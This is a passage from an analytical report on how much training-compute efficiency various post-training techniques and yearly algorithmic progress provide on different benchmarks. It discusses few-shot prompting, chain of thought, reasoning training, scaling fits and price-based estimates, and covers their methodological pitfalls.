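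OpenAI's results for plain GPT-3 suggest why the gains differ. On the film reviews in SST, adding examples to the prompt raised the 6-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 93.0%, above the 89.8% of the largest model without examples. On HellaSwag, examples raised it only from 67.3% to 67.7%. HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, which language models already predict, so examples add little. Labelling a review has an arbitrary format, which a model may not recognise without examples. SuperGLUE has many tasks of this sort, such as answering yes or no to whether one sentence follows from another. A large few-shot gain can therefore mean that the baseline misunderstood the format, and is weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

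Chain-of-thought prompting lets the model write down intermediate results, which helps most on tasks that need several steps in sequence. With PaLM, the gain was more than 67× on joining letters taken from several words, which is easy one letter at a time but hard to do at once. The gain was about 9× on GSM8K and on MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems, and smaller on other mathematics tests. Gains were mostly smaller on common-sense questions too, except for a set about sports, where the gain was again about 9×.

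The survey's appendix gives much lower estimates for a second model family, as the discussion of baselines above explained. The estimates are 1.2× on MMLU, 1.3× on LogiQA (logic puzzles), 1.4× on TruthfulQA, 1.4× and 1.5× on two sets of school science questions, 1.7× on OpenBookQA (also science) and 2× on HellaSwag. Each comes from a line through two models, so their order means little. The contrast with letter-joining is more informative, because most of these questions depend on a fact or a judgement and need few written steps. AQuA, the algebra set with the meaningless multiplier of 0.05, also fits the pattern, since chain of thought raised the larger model's score there by more than 10 points.

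### Selective reporting and the multiplication of gains

Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make their technique look good. They add that a survey can only calculate a multiplier if a paper includes a larger model without the technique, and researchers are more likely to include one when the comparison favors it. The highest published multipliers may therefore come from benchmarks on which extra compute improves scores only slightly.

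The gain from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser, probably differed by benchmark. It was about 13× on a set of questions that ask for long explanations and more than 220× on TruthfulQA, partly because the researchers also had the model write several answers and submitted the best. But plain GPT-3 hardly improved with size on TruthfulQA, and InstructGPT's gain on that benchmark was also very high.

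The survey's procedure also favours high estimates. Where several pairs of models gave a lower bound for the same benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest. That is reasonable if the gain is the same at every scale, because the highest lower bound is then the most informative. But if the gain varies with scale, or luck affects the scores, this rule selects the most favourable case. The range includes low values only because some papers, such as those on InstructGPT and Toolformer, reported their failures.

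Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combined techniques gain less than the product of their separate multipliers, though they found few studies with the data to check. OpenAI's scores on SST allow a rough test with the smallest GPT-3. Few-shot examples alone added 25 points and instruction training alone added 22, but together they added only about 25. On a straight line through plain GPT-3's scores, the separate gains equal about 55× and 34×, which multiply to about 1,900×, while the combined gain equals about 50×. Part of the shortfall arises because 47 extra points would have taken the score past 100%. But the two techniques also overlap, since both show the model what kind of answer the task requires.

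Google DeepMind added six improvements, one after another, to a model with about a billion weights for its programming system AlphaCode. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although the score fell slightly after three of the six steps. Davidson and colleagues estimate the combined gain at about 6×.

### Instruction tuning on newer models

Recent studies of instruction tuning mostly report changes in score, not multipliers, but they confirm that the effect varies. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared eight model families on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. The changes ranged from a loss of under 2 points to a gain of 5 to 9 points, with noise of about 1.2 points from the small question set. According to the paper, this training is aimed more directly at instruction-following tests such as IFEval. In *Epidemiology of Large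 Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, instruction tuning raised scores from zero on some of the 94 tasks and lowered them on a few others.

Gains also depend on model size. On a Polish exam benchmark, *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) reports that instruction tuning changed the scores of nine models by between −1.8 and +3.5 points. It added 3.5 points to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 1.8 to the version with 70 billion, and the larger model also gained less in the Yi and Bielik families. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) likewise reports substantial gains for small models, mainly on mathematics, and mixed, often marginal gains for large ones. A multiplier from a model with 1.3 billion weights may therefore poorly predict how much the same kind of training improves a much larger model.

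## How gains from reasoning training differ by task

Reasoning training, unlike chain-of-thought prompting, changes the model itself. Developers train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that end in a correct answer. The trained model makes better use of a chain of thought of a given length and also writes much longer ones.

The gain in score therefore comes partly from training and partly from extra computation at answer time, which the multiplier does not include. A reasoning model's multiplier also varies within a single benchmark, because the model's score depends on how long it reasons.

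### Multipliers for the first reasoning models

In 2025, about a year after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training in terms of compute. It fitted a sigmoid to the scores of a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match a reasoning model. It then divided this by the training compute of the non-reasoning model that the reasoning model was probably built on. Reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to that compute, so leaving it out makes little difference.

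The multiplier on GPQA Diamond was about 9× for o1 compared with GPT-4o, its presumed predecessor. Epoch AI also used MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest, and made similar estimates for Anthropic's Claude models. The results were between 1× and 100×, centered around 10×.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens for its answer, had a multiplier four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, which is a modest difference for estimates this uncertain. OpenAI's models had higher multipliers on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but Claude's was higher on MATH Level 5. Both benchmarks test competition mathematics, so this reversal probably doesn't reflect a real difference between kinds of ability.

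Epoch AI partly guessed which models to pair. It also uses GPT-4o as the starting point for OpenAI's later model o3, but considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic described the newer model without extended thinking as an upgrade of the older one. Any other improvements in that upgrade would be counted as gains from reasoning. Other developers' models could not be used because there were too few Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models to fit a curve and no compute estimates for Gemini.

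The fitted curve can also bias the multiplier in either direction. Epoch AI warns that newer models in a family benefit from better pre-training methods as well as more compute, which makes the curve too steep and the multiplier too low. But the calculation divides by GPT-4o's compute without adjusting for GPT-4o's score. If GPT-4o scores above the curve, o1's multiplier is inflated by GPT-4o's lead over older models.

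Epoch AI also compared average scores across its collection of benchmarks, including some unpublished results. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Two of the benchmarks with almost no gain were GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location, and a creative writing test by Lech Mazur. Benchmarks consist mostly of closed questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning models, so the share of real-world tasks without a gain may well be higher than 10%.

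### How much comes from longer answers

Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. It concluded that the two contributed about equally. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the share credited to training still included some extra computation at answer time.

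Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same data to correct for output length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them to estimate the score it would get if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own is the effect of training when both models write the same amount.

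| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

When answers are the same length, reasoning training gives only a small gain on each of these benchmarks, and the gain is smallest on the benchmark with the largest total gain. Almost all of the difference in total gain between the benchmarks comes from how much a longer answer helps. The evidence comes from one assumed pair of models, and on Mock AIME the older model scored so close to the minimum that a straight-line trend is doubtful. Ord found that with an S-shaped trend, the training effect was still much smaller than the effect of longer answers.

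However, the older model could not have earned the points in the third column just by writing more. Reasoning training taught the newer model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long. The split shows where the computation is used, but it is little help in estimating what a developer could have achieved without the training.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's reasoning models that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time. Developers could make increases of that size at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning, so a multiplier from the first reasoning models is a poor guide to the gains from the next round of training.

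*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a rise in answer-time computation can reflect larger tasks rather than a higher cost for the same work. Larger tasks take a model more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. Redwood suggests tracking a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost on the same task. The distinction matters most for comparisons over several years, in which models move on to larger tasks. It matters less for Ord's table, where both models answer the same questions.

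Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change only how long it reasons. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, did this with 11 models and 820 problems that no model could have seen in training. On their ability scale, the tested models span about 3 units. Going from a medium to a high thinking budget added 0.26 units on logical problems and 0.22 on quantitative ones, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial problems. Going from low to medium, spatial problems gained the most, at 0.42 units. So which ability gains most depends on the starting budget. The gains differ only about twofold, perhaps because each problem deliberately mixes several abilities.

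### Reasoning data or a larger model

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Scale or Reason?* using distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Their main teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, answered the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on one set of answers or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

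Students trained on reasoning did better than students of the same size trained on short answers in 28 of 40 comparisons. But the reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took more compute. At equal compute, a larger student trained on short answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-weight student trained on short answers roughly matched a 3-billion-weight student trained on reasoning, while using a fifth of the training compute. The paper is inconsistent about the largest students. According to one passage, short answers gave better results at every size for a given amount of training compute, but according to another, reasoning did better on open-ended tasks from 7 billion weights upwards.

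These compute figures cover only fine-tuning. That suits a developer who downloads a model and adapts it, but a compute-equivalent gain also has to include pre-training, which takes far more compute for a larger student. If all the students saw the same amount of text in pre-training, their total compute is roughly proportional to their size, and linear interpolation between the published scores for neighbouring sizes gives a rough estimate of the multipliers.

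| Type of benchmark | Gain, 1.5B student | Multiplier | Gain, 3B student | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +23.5 points | 6.3× | +12.5 points | 4.2× |
| General, multiple-choice | −0.2 points | about 1× | +3.6 points | 1.5× |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +19.6 points | 3.8× | +15.5 points | more than 4.7× |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +14.8 points | 1.7× | +10.6 points | 3.5× |

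Counted this way, reasoning data usually helps more than a larger model does, whereas the larger model usually helps more when only fine-tuning compute is counted. Neither count includes the extra computation at answer time.

At both sizes in the table, the open-ended benchmarks have higher multipliers than the multiple-choice ones, whether or not the subject is mathematics. Boizard and colleagues likewise concluded that answer format predicts the value of reasoning data, while subject hardly does. They checked this on law, code and physics, with one open-ended and one multiple-choice benchmark for each, and reasoning data was again more worthwhile on the open-ended ones. Part of the reason is that a model without reasoning answers a multiple-choice question in very few tokens, so reasoning increases the compute needed by a larger factor than on open-ended questions.

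Still, subject matters more than that conclusion suggests. Among student models with 7 billion weights, reasoning data added about 22 points on multiple-choice mathematics but only 5 on general multiple-choice questions. Comparing formats is also difficult because the benchmarks differ in content. The general open-ended benchmarks ask a model to find answers in a passage or follow instructions, whereas the multiple-choice ones test facts and common sense. For code, the comparison is between exam questions and summaries of C programs. It is therefore too simple to say either that mathematics as such gains most or that only format counts.

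The training data also affects which tasks gain. When the reasoning texts covered only mathematics, the smallest student scored 23.6 points lower on general open-ended tasks than a student trained on short answers to the same problems, while the largest student lost only 1.6 points. Reinforcement learning may do less damage than distillation. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared the two methods using one set of mathematics problems and a 14-billion-weight model. Reinforcement learning raised scores on nearly all of the non-reasoning benchmarks, while training on worked solutions left them flat or lowered them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found less harm from reinforcement learning, although the gains outside mathematics were limited.

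### What improves from one reasoning model to the next

A newer reasoning model can raise a benchmark score by solving problems that older models never solved, or by solving the same problems more consistently. It can also need fewer tokens, which raises the score only if the token budget is tight. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured these three effects separately at the UK's AI Security Institute by giving each model five attempts at every task. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solved at least twice. Its reliability is the share of its attempts at those tasks that succeeded, and its efficiency is the number of tokens it needed to solve them.

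Most of the benchmark comparisons covered three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The hacking exercises covered an overlapping set of ten models. The last column below, calculated from these results, shows roughly how many points were gained per tenfold increase in tokens beyond the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens needed | Points per tenfold increase in tokens |
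|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Higher | Higher | Fewer | – |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Higher | Higher | Fewer | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Higher | Higher | Fewer | 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | Higher | Higher | No clear change | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Higher | Higher | No clear change | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Higher | No clear change | Fewer | 0.1 |

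Reach was the only measure that improved on all six benchmarks. It rose most on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, largely because newer models solved harder tasks, and least on SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench the clearest improvement was in efficiency, so a score at a generous token budget would not show most of it. On FrontierMath newer models solved more problems without clearly using fewer tokens on each.

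Comparisons at one fixed budget can mislead because they don't show the slope, the gain per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues report a further gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench from raising the budget by a factor of 1.4, and 11.7 points on FrontierMath from raising it by a factor of 10. Per tenfold increase, the two gains are fairly close. The gain on HealthBench is much smaller, at 0.3 points for 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is weak evidence by itself because it rests on twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

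The study does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because all of these are reasoning models and the newer ones surely differ in pre-training too. A new estimate like Epoch AI's would be hard to make today. The recent entries in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, are all reasoning models, so there is no obvious current family of non-reasoning models to use as a baseline.

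### Do tasks with checkable answers gain most?

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can compare the answer to a contest problem with the answer key, but no program can reliably grade a short story. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Jason Wei argued more generally that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check. Epoch AI offered a similar explanation for the contrast between Mock AIME and creative writing. It also cited a report that OpenAI found o1-preview, an early version of o1, hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

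GeoBench fits this rule least well, because reasoning models barely improved on it even though its answers are easy to check. NOTA6 (2026), in the Chinese-language commentary *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: an objectively right answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, little noise, and a graded score. Guessing a photograph's coordinates meets all five, since a program can compute the distance to the true location.

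Epoch AI suggests that weak image perception may limit the models, and that developers probably put less effort into this task than into mathematics. Weak perception can't fully explain the result, because reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, is an exception in the other direction. On it, o1 and several other reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

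Reasoning can also help some tasks much more than others when their answers are equally checkable. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off on two sets of factual questions. Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, than on the simpler SimpleQA. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in sentiment labelling. Reasoning lowered the score in 14% of comparisons when the labels were fine-grained emotions, but in 36% to 57% when the labels were simpler. In both studies, reasoning had better results on the tasks that required more working out.

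Even that is not a reliable predictor. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can infer what other people think and feel, and found that reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on the ToMBench benchmark but worse in every pairing on ToMATO. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports changes from +13.9 to −8.9 points across spatial tasks, averaging only +0.9, although a default budget of 1,024 tokens may have cut some of the reasoning short.

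Some apparent exceptions come from models that had little room to improve. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which uses tasks with exactly checkable answers about the characters in a word or string, thinking made almost no difference to one model and lowered another's score in some settings. But scores on several of the tasks were already close to the maximum. Gains also vary by model. On multiple-choice actuarial questions, *ActuBench* (2026) found an average gain of about 3.5 points across six pairs, but Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 2 points.

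Checkable answers make reinforcement learning possible, but a gain also requires that developers train for the task and that working through steps helps to solve it. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, so we can't tell from its large gains which condition matters most. Results on GeoBench suggest that checkable answers alone are not enough.

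## Yearly efficiency gains measured on separate benchmarks

Developers change the architecture, training text and post-training together from year to year, and they rarely publish how much each change contributed. Researchers can still estimate the combined effect as a yearly rate by comparing many released models on one benchmark at a time.

### Estimating a yearly rate

One method is to pick a score and find the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date. A line through these record-setting models shows how fast the required compute falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, applies this method at several levels of a combined capability index and estimates an overall gain of about 60× a year. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, and Epoch AI mentions one such line that implied a gain of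 30,000× a year.

The other method fits one equation to all the models. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so researchers first convert each score $S$, written as a fraction, into log-odds, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$. This turns a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100% into a straight line. They then fit

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = a + b\,\log_{10} C + g\,t$$

where $t$ is the release date in years. A tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the log-odds, and a release one year later at the same compute adds $g$. As with a single technique, dividing the gain by the slope gives the logarithm of the multiplier, so the yearly efficiency gain is $10^{g/b}$. With $b = 0.8$ and $g = 0.4$, for example, it is 3.2×.

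The equation requires models whose compute and release date vary independently, but developers have used more compute almost every year, so the newest models also tend to be the largest. The fit can therefore attribute gains from compute to time, or the reverse. The equation also assumes that all developers are equally good at any one time. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, acknowledges that one of his papers made this assumption, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The pre-training estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars.

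### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the 3× a year that many later studies use. They gathered results for over 400 models on three text collections, two from Wikipedia and an older one called the Penn Treebank, and could use about 231 of them. Their measure was loss, the error in predicting text. They began with a standard scaling law,

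$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. They then let the effective values of $N$ and $D$ grow exponentially with the release date, so that a later model behaves like a larger one with more training text. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. Epoch AI has since widened the range to between 1.5× and 64×, using updated data.

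This result can't show whether progress was faster on one text collection than on another, because the equation behind it has only one rate of progress for all three. The equation does have separate values of $A$ and $B$ for each collection. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, some with separate rates of progress, and selected this one mainly for its predictions on models left out of the fit. Separate rates would still have revealed little about mathematics or instruction following, because all three collections test the same skill. The study also leaves out post-training.

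A few large steps account for much of the average yearly gain. Epoch AI puts the Transformer's contribution at almost two years of progress, and that of the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text at 8 to 16 months.

### The best attainable score for a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied six benchmarks instead of text prediction. They asked what score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good post-training, and whether that score rises over time. They used existing test results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Most of the existing results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Two of the benchmarks are new to this report: BBH,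 a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MuSR, a set of multi-step puzzles such as murder mysteries.

The sigmoid fitted to each benchmark follows the 0.98 quantile, which is the score that 98% of models with the same compute do not exceed. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models remain above it.

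The highest score at each level of compute would be a less reliable guide. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base reached only 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they note that such isolated high scores can come from leaked questions or from training aimed at the benchmark. The highest score also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if methods don't improve.

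To look for change over time, they split the leaderboard into models from before July 2024 and models from each of the next three quarters. They fitted the curve to one period and calculated the share of models in the next period that scored above it. If that share was clearly more than 2%, the boundary had moved up.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Movement of the boundary | Gap between base models and the boundary |
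|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Some, mainly early | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Upward | Large |
| BBH | 70.0% | Little | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Little | Small |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Little | Small |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Little | Small |

The last column shows how far models fall short of the boundary before any post-training. On MMLU-Pro they are already close to it, so post-training can add little. The boundary moved only on the two benchmarks with large gaps. On the others, the best new models needed about as much compute as the best old ones to reach the same score, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1×.

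However, the quarterly test could easily miss slow progress. At 3× a year, three months of progress is equivalent to a 1.3-fold increase in compute, which would raise scores by only 1.4 points at the slope Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond (12 points per tenfold increase in compute). Zhang and colleagues also count a boundary as stable if the share of models below it is within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so the share above it could double from 2% to 4% and still pass. Even a flat line that ignores compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

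The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves are better evidence because they extend to March 2026. A full year of 3× efficiency gains would add almost 6 points on GPQA Diamond, yet the old boundary still held for the best of these models on nearly every benchmark. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose for models with a lot of compute but hardly at all for smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues separately checked AIME 2025 and found no clear sign that leaked questions had inflated scores.

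Many of the thousands of models on the leaderboard share a base model, so they are not fully independent. For example, 633 of them are versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, all with the same pre-training compute. Only 26 base models have at least ten entries in any one period.

The scoring method may also have hidden some progress. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, the leaderboard checks which listed option the model rates as most probable, so the model never writes out its reasoning. The model has to write an answer on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the only two benchmarks where the boundary moved. Reasoning training gave o1 a gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, but such a gain could not appear on the leaderboard's version of GPQA.

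Stability also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the boundary rose a lot on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, then stopped rising on all benchmarks. By then, more compute brought little or no improvement except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect the tests were too old or their questions had leaked. Among leading commercial models, they found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5 or Mock AIME. A higher score on those two tests can't be converted into a multiplier because the baseline doesn't rise with compute.

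A second analysis by Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict the stable boundary on MMLU-Pro, but it holds the number of weights constant, not the compute. For models with 13 billion weights, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the period of their data, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so training a 13-billion-weight model on the newer amount of text takes nine times the compute. The extra text could explain much of the rise on MMLU-Pro, but the rise on MATH Level 5 looks too large to explain this way.

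### Typical models on knowledge tests

A boundary fitted to the top 2% of models can stay still while most other models improve. Suppose the best models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 56% two years in a row, while the median model trained with the same compute rises from 30% to 45% because more developers adopt the leaders' methods. The typical developer now needs much less compute to reach 45%, but the leaders still need 10^24 FLOP to reach 56%.

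Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this kind of average progress from the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models without reasoning training. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation resembles the one above, but it uses three release periods instead of a continuous date and adds a separate term for each major developer. In log-odds, a tenfold increase in compute was worth 0.789, and a release in the last period instead of the first was worth 0.692. The efficiency gain is therefore

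$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

The 7.5× gain on MMLU-Pro averages roughly 3.5× a year, since the midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart. The same method gave 11× on MATH Level 5, but the difference may not be real. The MMLU-Pro figure ranges from 3.6× to 16× within two standard errors, counting only the uncertainty in the time effect.

The estimate also changes a lot with the sample. The table below applies the formula to the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues published for smaller groups of models.

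| Models | Effect of tenfold compute (log-odds) | Effect of later release (log-odds) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

On the same benchmark and over the same years, the gain for the major developers' larger models is about 30 times as high as for their smaller ones. Part of the difference arises because compute raised the larger models' scores less steeply. If it had raised them as steeply as the smaller models' scores, the larger models' gain would be 5.4×. The exact figures deserve little weight, because each half has only 61 models and the time effect for the smaller half isn't distinguishable from zero.

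Differences between developers were larger than the average change over time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. After adjusting for compute, developer and date, they also found a 41-fold gap in efficiency on MMLU-Pro between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles within the same company. On MATH Level 5, the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Estimates of the yearly rate can therefore vary considerably depending on which models a study includes.

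Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Its training compute fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens. The published figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7×10^23 FLOP, more than training Flan-UL2 did. The 50-fold reduction therefore applies only to a developer who already has the larger model.

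The 7.5× gain came before the period in which the boundary was stable, so the two results do not conflict. Compared with the first period, the later-release effect was 0.702 for models from October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for later models. On this estimate, typical models had made all of the gain by the middle of 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested their first boundary on models released from July 2024. Both studies therefore point to little progress on MMLU-Pro in the following nine months, though they share much of the same leaderboard data.

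Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which is about five years older, on MMLU at equal training compute. It converted the newer model's lead into an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, based on how scores rose with training compute in other GPT models. Over the full period, that implies a total gain of roughly 40× to 4,000×. Some of the gain may come from reasoning training, which gpt-oss-20b had and the other models did not.

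Most of those five years came before mid-2024, so this result is also compatible with a stable boundary since then. But the boundary is evidence against a constant rate of efficiency gains. If efficiency on knowledge tests had kept improving by 2× to 5× a year, the best open models of early 2026 should have exceeded the old MMLU-Pro boundary, unless the leaderboard's scoring method obscured the improvement.

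### The falling price of a fixed score

Most companies keep the training compute of their commercial models secret but publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses these prices to measure how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. It calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price per token, with prices from between April 2024 and November 2025. It relates this cost to the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

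The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on practice AIME problems. The average fall was similar on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. That estimate is based on only 21 prices from 19 models, compared with 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA Diamond. Including models that were not the best value for money reduced the estimates by almost half.

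Other studies found larger differences between tasks. Epoch AI's earlier study by Cottier and colleagues found that the token price of a given performance fell by 10× to 1,000× a year. For two mathematics tests, Erol and colleagues found 24.5× on MATH 500, a selection from MATH, but only 3.2× on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues, who report these figures, say their own estimates are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out early years that may have been unusual, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Within GPQA Diamond, their estimates still ranged from 1.7× a year for the lowest scores to 31× for the highest.

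Prices also reflect better chips and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which have less room for large profit margins because any company can sell access to them. After also removing the effect of falling hardware costs, they estimated an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22×, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. Competition seems to have mattered most for models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, where the prices of closed models dropped suddenly but those of open models did not.

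Even the adjusted figure measures the computation needed to run a model, which can fall without any reduction in the computation needed to train it. For example, Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3-8B on about 15 trillion, so each took between 7 and 9×10^23 FLOP to train. They score within a few points of each other on MMLU, but Llama 3-8B has about a ninth of the weights and costs far less to run. The gain measured by price would therefore be large, while the compute-equivalent gain would be close to 1×.

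The price of a fixed score can also fall while the newest models become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. Higher spending contributed much less to the gains on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The AIME result is surprising because Ord attributed 92% of one reasoning model's gain on such problems to longer answers. But Ord counted tokens for one pair of models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars over 19 months in which tokens became cheaper.

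### Gains from different years do not always multiply

Forecasters often compound a yearly rate over several years, which is only correct if each year's gain applies to the same tasks as earlier gains. Suppose better training data makes models ten times more efficient at learning arithmetic in one year, programming in the next and instruction following in the year after that. The product of the gains is 1,000×, but the compute needed to learn any one task has fallen by at most 10×.

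Gains compound only if each improvement keeps working in later and larger models and helps with the abilities that people care about by then. The Transformer has met both conditions so far. Strict filtering of web text may not, because a larger model can need more text than the filter leaves. Post-training data that helps ever smaller models pass an old exam may add nothing to the largest models. One argument for expecting gains to compound is that most well-known improvements, including the Chinchilla rule and probably reasoning training, carry over to larger models. Published yearly rates do not separate lasting improvements from temporary ones, so they can't be used to work out how much of the total gain compounds.

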